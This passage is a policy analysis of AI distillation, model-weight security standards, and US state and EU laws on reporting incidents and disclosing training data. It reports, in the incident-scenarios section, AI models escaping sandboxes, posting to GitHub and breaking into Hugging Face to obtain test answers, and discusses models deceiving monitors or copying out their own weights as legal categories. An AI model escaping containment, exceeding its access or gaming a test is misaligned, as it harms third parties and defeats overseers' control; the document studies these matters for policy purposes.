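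The CFAA becomes relevant when the distiller gets around a block. After *Van Buren*, an ordinary breach of terms is generally not a computer crime. But if the developer closes an account and the user returns under a false identity, the user has arguably entered a system that was closed to them. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get records from a public state website. The same reasoning covers someone who uses a customer's stolen login only to run a model, not to train another.

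Proving such a case may be difficult. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that a distiller can spread its requests over several developers and cloud companies, each of which sees only part of the campaign. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their inputs with the companies whose models it hosts, which protects the privacy of distillers as well as ordinary customers.

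#### How much harm it does

CNAS and Sokhansanj disagree about what the government should do because they disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that all the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model amounted to 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble unless it helped them. But it admits that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

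Sokhansanj wants the government to study the question before it adopts stronger measures. One of his main pieces of evidence is that DeepSeek made only 150,000 exchanges and yet has some of China's strongest models. The September figures weaken this point considerably, since 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days is more than 860,000 a day, but they don't show what DeepSeek gained from the exchanges. For now the case for acting against fraudulent accounts is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how much DeepSeek gained. Sokhansanj also supports such action.

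A new property right in model outputs would have wider effects, because it would let the largest developers stop others from learning from their models, although they trained those models on other people's writing. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the government. On 1 September the Justice Department argued in court that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and the following week the security agencies condemned Chinese laboratories for training on American models' outputs. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the agencies also object to false accounts and evasion. But if the wrong lies in the false accounts and evasion, the law should target those rather than the training.

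Congress has considered a narrower measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign distillers, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026. The executive branch can already restrict exports to companies by adding them to the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the executive branch had not done so over distillation by mid-October.

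### How well developers protect the weights

Since no court can recall a stolen copy, much depends on preventing the theft. The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identified 38 distinct ways in which someone might get at the weights, and estimated which attackers could manage each, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, explains. The report then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

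- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy targets;
- SL3: organized criminal groups and insiders;
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies;
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND offered the levels as preliminary benchmarks, and they have no legal force of their own. But a court could consider them when deciding whether a developer made the "reasonable efforts" that trade-secret law requires. That test would hardly require SL5, so a company could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service and still have a sound legal claim, though there would probably be no one within reach to sue.

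Developers have only partly used RAND's levels to describe their security. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted its own standard, ASL-3, for a new model. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state programs aimed specifically at the company. That is close to SL3 against outside attackers but weaker against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's levels directly, as recommendations for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. These recommendations are targets, so outsiders cannot learn from them how well the weights are protected today.

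Work on the highest security level is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a detailed standard, appeared in 2026 and aims for defenses that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A data center that met the standard would still not prevent distillation, which requires only the answers that the developer sells.

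## Duties to secure model weights and report their theft

New York, California and Illinois require the largest developers of frontier models to publish their own practices for protecting weights and to follow them, but no American law on frontier models sets a level of security that developers must reach. All three states' laws also require developers to report serious incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not have this condition, and neither did the first version of New York's law.

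### What New York changed

New York State Assembly bill A6453-B required large developers to report "safety incidents", which included the theft, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights. They also included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and unauthorized use of a model. A developer had to report an event only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", though the harm itself did not have to happen. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. A developer that lost control of its weights would therefore have had to consider what others could do with them.

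Under S8828, what matters is mostly what has already happened. The New York State Senate text replaces the safety incident with a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury; and
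- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

The new wording is wider than the old in one respect, because it includes modification. Someone could secretly alter a model's weights, for instance to plant a hidden behavior, without ever taking a copy. But here too, the developer does not have to report the change until it injures someone.

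The second kind of incident does not cover a human thief copying the weights, however much they are worth. A catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in damage to property instead of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and S8828 counts intangible property. But the damage must come from an incident in which the model itself helps to make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It is less clear whether a model copying itself out would be covered, since it would have evaded control and the lost secrecy might be worth more than $1 billion. The only loss S8828 excludes is a fall in the value of the company's shares.

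Both texts give the developer 72 hours to report. Under S8828 the period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. S8828 does not specify which date governs if the two differ, so a developer with a slow internal inquiry could argue for the later one. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a theft that threatens lives but has not yet injured anyone does not trigger it.

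The report can be short. S8828 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers send it to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas under A6453-B it would have gone to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. S8828 exempts the reports from New York's freedom-of-information law. A6453-B had no such clause, so officials would have had to rely on the general exemptions to withhold a report. Under S8828, the public may learn only the anonymized totals in the office's yearly reports, unless the developer or someone else discloses more.

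### A promise that binds the company that makes it

The main security duty in S8828 is separate from incident reporting. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes in detail how it handles ten matters, one of which is protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably describes any weights the developer has not published, including those of a model it sells as a service.

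S8828 requires the framework to cover weight security but does not specify how good the security must be. A6453-B came closer to setting a standard. It required a protocol with "reasonable" protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". It also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model, and deployment included a company's own use of the model. A court could have found a developer's security inadequate under that text. A company probably complies with S8828 if it does what it promised, even if it promised little.

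A company that promises a great deal can be fined for falling short even if nothing is stolen, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. California already has the same rule, and a dispute there shows how much the wording can matter. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

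OpenAI has since described its practices in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the compute thresholds in the laws, while its older *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that sometimes go beyond current legal requirements. Separating legal duties from voluntary ones in this way is sensible, but a company that puts its stricter security promises only in the voluntary document could argue that the attorney general has no power to enforce them.

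A company may redact parts of its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a complete account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them.

Under S8828, only large frontier developers need a framework and can face civil penalties, but smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. A cloud company that only stores another firm's weights has neither duty, even though its data center might be easier to steal from. S8828 addresses this risk indirectly by requiring the developer's framework to cover transfers by outside parties.

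S8828 caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the maximums in A6453-B. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A6453-B also let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance, but the penalties section of S8828 does not mention this power. Neither text lets a victim sue for a violation.

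### California, Illinois and the European code

New York took its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

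| Text | When the theft of weights is reportable | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6453-B (replaced) | If it gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney general and homeland security division | $10 million, then $30 million |
| S8828 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
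| California SB 53 | Same as S8828 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as S8828 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | European AI Office | None in the code; the AI Act allows 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

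All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. SB 53 has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, in which the theft of weights counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees the law's whistleblower section protects, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't create a duty to report. These employees may take concerns about a violation, or about a serious public danger, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Illinois protects employees similarly. S8828 has no whistleblower section, which weakens its framework duty, because an outsider can hardly tell whether a company is following its own security rules.

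Illinois goes furthest in checking those rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework from 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year to test whether they comply with it. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The audit covers the protection of weights, but the auditor assesses each company against its own commitments.

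The NYU Stern Center writes that New York had "initially passed" a similar audit requirement that negotiators later removed. A6453-B, the text the legislature passed in 2025, contains no audit clause, so the requirement must have been removed before that vote.

The European code is more specific about which attackers a developer should be able to stop. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

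A signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defenses should withstand. According to the code as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the goal must cover insiders and hostile groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is roughly RAND's SL3. The goal must cover state intelligence agencies only if the company expects them to attack. "Insider threats" include accidental leaks and AI models that copy out their own weights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased parameters and preventing unauthorized network access among the security measures that may be appropriate.

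The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A developer may therefore stop guarding an older model once someone publishes the weights of a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing the older model. S8828 has no such exemption, although a developer could write one into its own framework.

If someone takes the weights, a signatory must report the breach within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been harmed. The first report must describe the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that. Officials would learn far less from the short, plain statement that New York requires.

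### Four incidents under both New York texts

Suppose first that a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a leading model and nobody is hurt. Under A6453-B this is theft, and the developer would almost certainly have to report it if its own tests had shown that the model could help with weapons once someone removed its safeguards. If the model were weaker, the developer could argue that the theft was not evidence of increased risk. Under S8828 the developer has nothing to report, and it has violated the framework duty only if it failed to follow its published practices.

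The duty could arise later, if someone used the stolen copy to injure people. But the injury threshold makes reporting depend on something the developer may never learn, which is that its weights played a part, though it would usually know about the theft and what the model can do.

If an employee posts the weights online by mistake, A6453-B covers the event as an "inadvertent release", again subject to the test of increased risk. S8828 does not mention accidental release. The people who download the file arguably gain unauthorized access to the weights, but the developer must report this only if someone is injured. The developer's framework is more likely to be relevant, because an accidental upload is an unauthorized transfer by an insider. S8828 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and it defines deployment as making a model available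 to others for use or copying. Read literally, this rule could put the developer in breach over an accidental upload, though a court would probably not read it that way because it is meant for product launches.

A rival can distill a model without access to its weights, so the weights clause in A6453-B does not apply. But the bill also lists unauthorized use of a model, and a customer who distills a model against its terms of service is using it without authorization. Whether the developer must report this depends on what the rival learned. A campaign to copy a model's skill in virology might well be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, while one to copy the way it talks to customers would not. S8828 has no clause on unauthorized use, and the part of the framework on weights would not cover distillation either.

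For the last incident, suppose that a research model gains limited internet access, but nothing is stolen and nobody is hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a similar case from July 2026, in which OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped an isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

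Under A6453-B, such an event could count as a critical failure of controls or as a model acting on its own. The developer would then have to decide whether it was demonstrable evidence of increased risk. An escape through a badly configured connection might not be, but an escape in which the model found and exploited an unknown flaw would be harder to dismiss.

Under S8828, an event of this kind that injured no one could qualify only as deception. The model would have had to mislead its developer about what it was doing, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Reaching the internet would not be enough by itself. The state might still learn of the event eventually, because large frontier developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

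California has already applied the same definition to a more serious case. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. An official from the state's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

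One reason KQED gives is that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on another company. Their reading fits the text better. But they still doubt that the law clearly required a report, because it is uncertain whether the models deceived anyone and even harder to show that the event materially increased catastrophic risk.

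### Whether a report should wait for an injury

The case for the injury threshold is mostly practical. "Unauthorized access" to weights could describe an engineer who opens a file without the right permission, and a state office that received a report each time might overlook a serious one. Companies can also tell more easily whether someone has been hurt than whether an event is "demonstrable evidence" of a risk, especially within 72 hours of a break-in, while the same staff are trying to stop it. Because the three states share one definition, a developer can train its staff on a single rule, which it couldn't do if a legislature adopted a different one.

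Reporting stolen weights to a state agency also carries a security risk. The reports would describe weaknesses in a company's defenses, and the agency that collected them would become a target. S8828 limits access to developers' assessments of internal use and exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but neither precaution would stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

If developers must report a stolen model only after someone is hurt, the report comes too late for its main purpose. Officials who learn within days that a foreign service has a model that can help with cyberattacks can warn hospitals and power companies before an attack kills someone. Arnold and Llerena add that a law requiring reports only of mass casualties and enormous losses would give the government little information it would not already have. They want developers to report model theft and loss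 of control even when no harm has followed.

The worry about too many reports is weak for theft, because few companies train frontier models and the loss of a complete set of weights should be rare. If it turned out to be common, the government would have more reason to want the reports. The worry is stronger for A6453-B's vaguer categories, such as a model acting other than at a user's request, which might describe many ordinary malfunctions. New York could therefore keep the injury condition for mere access and drop it for exfiltration. That would bring its rule close to the European one without reviving the whole 2025 list.

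Arnold and Llerena also suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome. A developer could send a brief notice while it deals with the incident and a full account afterward. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports, and companies could submit some information in anonymized form, so that those that search hardest for problems aren't put at a disadvantage for finding them. The first suggestion largely answers the complaint about deadlines, because a company that has just discovered a theft can surely send a brief notice.

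Alignment with California may also stop being a reason to keep the threshold. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 4 September, Scott Wiener, who wrote that law, Alex Bores, who introduced A6453-B, and an Illinois legislator called for an industry-wide safety pact, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. A pact would be quicker than three amendments, but it would bind only the companies that joined.

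New York may not need an amendment to require notice of any exfiltration of frontier weights. S8828 allows the new office to adopt rules and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, and the office could try to use this power. A developer might object that the legislature deliberately covered only weight incidents that cause death or injury, and that an agency cannot undo that choice by rule. The office could fairly reply that the clause refers to *additional* requirements. Until it adopts such a rule, though, a developer can lawfully choose not to tell New York that a foreign government has stolen its weights.

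## What a training-data disclosure must contain

Lawmakers want developers to keep model weights secret but to disclose something about their training data. California has required this for generative AI since January 2026, and New York's legislature passed a nearly identical bill that June. New Mexico's HB 60 listed similar disclosures, but for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Wang and colleagues rightly object that one item on that list, the "factors in the data", is a poor fit for general-purpose models. But the other item they criticize, the "sources or owners of the datasets", appears to come from California's law, which the legislature wrote for generative AI.

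### California's twelve items and New York's copy

California's AB 2013 applies to developers that offer a generative AI system to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. Each developer must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers the twelve items listed in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. California re-enacted the section in a 2025 housekeeping bill, and AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows the list unchanged.

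The *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (2025), bill A6578-B in the New York State Assembly and S6955-A in the State Senate, repeats the twelve items in the same order and almost word for word. According to FastDemocracy's *A 6578*, the Assembly passed its bill on 5 May 2026, and on 4 June the Senate substituted it for S6955-A and passed it.

The New York bill does not require more detailed disclosures than California's law, although MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* says it does. The bill would cover slightly more systems, because it omits California's exemption for AI whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. Both measures exempt systems used only to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies. Their definitions of personal information come from different statutes, but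 a company that has posted a summary for California could probably post much the same one for New York.

The bill needs Governor Hochul's signature, and it isn't clear whether she has signed it. MultiState wrote in June that she had until the end of the year to decide. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in November. One veto stopped a different bill on generative AI, which would have required a warning to users that the information they receive may be inaccurate. Hochul objected that it also covered artistic content and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). No outlet seems to have reported a decision on the training-data bill by early December. Developers' first postings are due by 1 January 2027, so a signature in late December would leave them only days to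 comply, unless Hochul negotiates a later date with the legislature.

A6578-B also applies to companies that adapt other firms' models for public use. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a model does or how well it performs, and whoever makes such a modification is a developer. Such a developer has to describe only the data it used itself. The bill counts testing and validation as training, so a developer must describe the questions it used to test the model as well as the web pages it used to train it.

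### How HB 60 combined two kinds of list

New Mexico's committee substitute for HB 60 also calls its list a "high-level summary". Five of its nine items closely follow California's. For example, both require developers to disclose how they cleaned or modified their data, including "the intended purpose of those efforts in relation to" the system. New Mexico's drafters very likely took that phrase from California, which had enacted its version about three months before HB 60 appeared.

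HB 60 added items on factors, demographic groups and geography, and let the state Department of Justice add others by rule. The additions suit the rest of the bill, which was mainly about discrimination. The bill also dropped six of California's items, including the number of data points. That omission is odd, because a buyer needs the number to make sense of the demographic shares. If 1% of the borrowers in a dataset are over 75, that is 500 people in a dataset of 50,000 but only 20 in one of 2,000.

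The table applies the lists to two invented datasets. The first is 50,000 files from a lender, each labelled to show whether the borrower repaid. A vendor uses them to train a model that predicts default. The example uses a non-bank lender because HB 60 treats banks as compliant if they already follow equivalent rules. The second dataset is a web crawl (pages that software downloads automatically) of 5 million sites, used to train a general-purpose model. California's law and New York's bill would not cover the loan model because it is not generative.

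| Item | Required by | Loan files | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | All three | One lender | The crawl; owners of most pages unknown |
| Whether purchased or licensed | All three | Licensed from the lender | Mostly neither |
| Types of data points or labels | All three | "Repaid" or "defaulted" | Text, code and images |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | All three | Probably little or none | Yes |
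| Cleaning and its purpose | All three | Removal of incomplete files | Removal of spam and duplicates |
| Period of collection | All three | 2018 to 2023 | 2013 to the present |
| Factors the system uses | HB 60 | Income, debts and 28 others | No such list exists |
| Share of each demographic group | HB 60 | Age known, race often missing | Unknown |
| Regions of collection | HB 60 | New Mexico | Worldwide |
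| How the data serve the system's purpose | California and New York | Past loans help to predict default | Varied text teaches general language skills |
| Number of data points | California and New York | 50,000 | Trillions of tokens |
| Personal information | California and New York | Yes | Yes |
| Aggregate consumer information | California and New York | No | Probably some |
| Dates of first use | California and New York | March 2024 | June 2025 |
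| Synthetic data | California and New York | No | Depends on the rest of the training data |

The vendor could fill in most of HB 60's list for the loan files in an afternoon, and the answers would be useful. A lender that sees postal codes among the factors can ask whether they stand in for ethnicity. If few borrowers in the files were over 75, the model's predictions for that group may be unreliable.

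Even here the list has problems. Federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans, so a vendor working with car loans might have to estimate those shares from names and addresses. The copyright item, which covers whether the data include anything protected or are "entirely in the public domain", is also awkward. Facts about a borrower's income are not protected by copyright, but calling confidential files public domain would be strange. The item comes from a law about books and pictures, and HB 60 applies it to software for which it means little. This is the reverse of the mistake that Wang and colleagues describe.

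### Which items fail for general-purpose models

The item on factors does not work for a language model, which has no equivalent of the 30 inputs that the loan model's developer chose. If a lender pastes an application into a chatbot and asks whether to approve it, the lender supplies the relevant facts in the application and the instructions. Another provision of HB 60 already covered part of this by requiring the lender to tell a rejected applicant the source and type of data that the system processed. Changing the applicant's name and comparing the answers would be a better way for the lender to find out whether the name also affects the chatbot's answer than asking the developer for a list of factors.

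The demographic item, which Wang and colleagues do not mention in their criticism, is at least as hard to satisfy. It requires the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender or racial group "in each dataset". Web pages seldom include their authors' age or ethnicity, and it isn't clear whether the item covers the people who wrote a page or the people described in it. The geographical item is easy to answer for a crawl, but the answer "worldwide" gives a New Mexico employer almost no information.

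The item on sources or owners is easier to apply to general-purpose models. Their developers use identifiable datasets too, such as licensed newspaper archives and Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. They can name these even if they can't name the owner of every page, and because the item says "sources *or* owners", that may be enough. But such an answer can be very short. According to an article from the law firm ECJ Law, California's legislature adopted "high-level summary" in place of a stricter "description of each dataset", but it is doubtful whether a bare list of sources that doesn't show who supplied which dataset would satisfy the item. New York's bill has the same wording, so the same doubt would arise there.

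For generative models, California already requires disclosure of the data's sources or owners, along with HB 60's items on data types, copyright, licensing, cleaning and dates. Neither California nor New York requires disclosure of factors, demographic shares or regions. The criticism by Wang and colleagues therefore holds for one of the two items they quote and for the demographic item.

A company's ability to answer an item depends more on the dataset than on the kind of model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on the 50,000 loan files. It can give the ages of the borrowers in those files, but not the ages of the people in the web pages that the original developer used. Under HB 60, the company would have become a developer by turning a general model into a high-risk system. It would then have owed its customers a summary of the data "used to train" the system, which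 seems to include the original training data. The original developer would not have had to supply that information, because its own model was not high-risk. California and New York avoid this problem by asking only about data that the developer itself used.

The natural-language exclusion would have exempted many chatbots from HB 60's list. The misfit would mostly have affected firms that adapt a general model for hiring or lending.

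### Who receives the answers

HB 60 would have required developers to give the summary to businesses that received the system and, within 90 days of a request, to the state Department of Justice, but not to a rejected borrower. Developers could have withheld trade secrets, information protected by other laws, and anything whose disclosure would create a security risk for them. The material they sent the state would have been exempt from public-records requests.

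But a developer that withheld something would have had to notify "all affected consumers" and give its reasons. A developer that sells to a lender usually doesn't know who applied for a loan, so it could hardly have notified the applicants without the lender's help.

For the lender's own impact assessment, HB 60 required the vendor to supply, "to the extent feasible", information about the dataset, "including all model input data and training data". Read literally, this is much more than a summary and could mean giving 50,000 people's loan files to every lender that bought the model. Privacy law or the trade-secret exemption would presumably have prevented this. The drafters probably meant a description of the data and should have written that.

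California and New York instead require developers to post the summary publicly. This makes sense for generative AI because many people who want the information, such as novelists who suspect a developer used their books, are not customers.

Neither text lets developers withhold trade secrets, and neither has its own enforcement clause. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* also points out that California's law does not define "high-level". State attorneys general may be able to act under general consumer-protection law, but a developer that posts two vague paragraphs could argue that it complied. HB 60 would have let both the department and individual consumers sue, although consumers could have sought only a declaration or an injunction, plus their legal fees.

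### The European template

The European Union also requires a public summary of training data, but it gives developers a template to fill in. Article 53 of the AI Act sets the requirement for providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission published the template in July 2025. Providers identify the model and give the approximate amount of each kind of data. They describe their public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data, and explain how they respected copyright holders' requests to exclude their work and how they removed illegal content.

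Some of the required answers can be very rough. For text, the middle of three size bands runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models can fall in the same band even if one learned from thousands of times as much text. Providers say whether they have licensed data from copyright holders but need not name the other party.

The rule on crawled pages is more demanding. A provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. For the crawl in the table, it would have to list 500,000 domains. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so they would list 1,000 for the same crawl.

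A newspaper can look itself up in such a list, which California's law does not make possible. The list is less useful to a novelist, whose own website would probably be among the 4.5 million that the provider leaves out. If the developer copied the novel from a large file-sharing site, the list would name the site but not the book. Ranking by size also favors sites with a lot of text over those whose text is rare or valuable.

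The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of a model released in September 2025 therefore had to supply a summary at once, but the Commission had no power to fine it for failing to do so until 2 August 2026.

The AI Act deals with the loan model separately. The act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, among other things. These duties don't require a public summary of the data. The EU keeps apart the two sets of questions that HB 60 put in one list. New Mexico could have done the same in a much shorter law by applying the demographic and factor items only to data that a developer collected or chose for a particular decision.

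### What developers have published

The documents companies released with their models in 2025 show how general a description of training data can be. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists publicly available information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 and xAI's for Grok 4 list much the same categories and add data the companies generated internally. A reader could not tell from these descriptions whether any of the three companies had trained on a particular newspaper's articles.

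AI companies posted separate training-data disclosures in response to California's deadline. Shen, Liu and colleagues (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026) compared those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found none specific enough. xAI challenged the law in court.

The available scores mostly predate the law. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades major developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 34% for training data in 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In the next edition, from December 2025, the average overall score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, and the index listed training data among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers had changed their questions between editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. IBM's score suggests that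 a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though IBM competes less directly with the leading chatbot developers.

The index records whether a company discloses information, not whether the information helps anyone. Shen and colleagues make this point about its ten indicators on data, which cover matters such as size, composition and the presence of copyrighted material. They see the same weakness in statutes and call it a "specification gap". Legislators name a goal, such as protecting privacy or copyright, but require information that is not enough to achieve it. The copyright indicator has this problem because copyright applies automatically to nearly everything people write. The answer is yes for any large crawl, so neither a novelist nor a court would learn anything from it.

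### Checking a summary, and asking for more

Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether a summary is true. They can't rely on getting a model to reproduce a book it was trained on. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorize a text without ever producing it, and that even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only some of it. The same passage may also appear on many sites, which makes its source hard to establish. Nor can outsiders learn by questioning the model whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid its data workers. Complaints from those workers, or from the firms that sold the data, may be the best evidence available.

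Omissions are harder to detect than false entries. If a developer reports using a dataset, researchers with access to that dataset can test whether the model predicts its contents better than similar text from elsewhere. To show that the developer omitted a dataset, they first have to guess which one.

Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of data, which are mostly what current laws require, from access to the data itself. A developer could provide access without publishing everything, by offering a search service that lets people check whether a particular book, web page or piece of code is in the dataset. This would answer the novelist's question more directly than any of the lists. The service would have to handle near-copies and avoid counting a review that quotes two pages of a novel as the novel itself, and someone would still have to check that the developer's answers were honest.

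Several proposals call for more detailed lists instead. The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence transparency for journalism act*, bill A8595, would make developers post information about the news material they used and let journalism providers sue. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, says in *New York’s stalled AI bill would have blurred the line* that the bill would have required an account of every web address, which it considers an unusually high bar. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemized list of all copyrighted content used in training and in later uses such as fine-tuning and retrieving documents to answer a question. A US bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to publish records of the data used to train models and the data used to run them, and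 to update the second set monthly. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

An itemized list would show authors whether a developer used their books, which they need to know before deciding whether to object, ask for payment or sue. As *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* points out, even an itemized list would not show how much a book influenced a model's answers.

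Crawling software normally records the address of every page it downloads, so a developer that kept its records could produce a list of those pages automatically. This makes the size of a crawl a weaker objection to requiring such a list than it seems. Identifying the owner of each text is much harder, but a law could leave that to the owners, who can search the list for their own sites. Developers mostly object to letting competitors see the list.

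## Trade-secret and free-speech objections to dataset disclosure

California's dataset disclosure law, AB 2013, has no exemption for trade secrets. On 29 December 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing the law. The next day the company posted a general description of its training data, which it said revealed no secrets. In *xAI v. Bonta* it argues that the law takes its property without payment, forces it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague.

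On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case proceeds. xAI appealed (No. 26-1591) to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard argument on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains in force.

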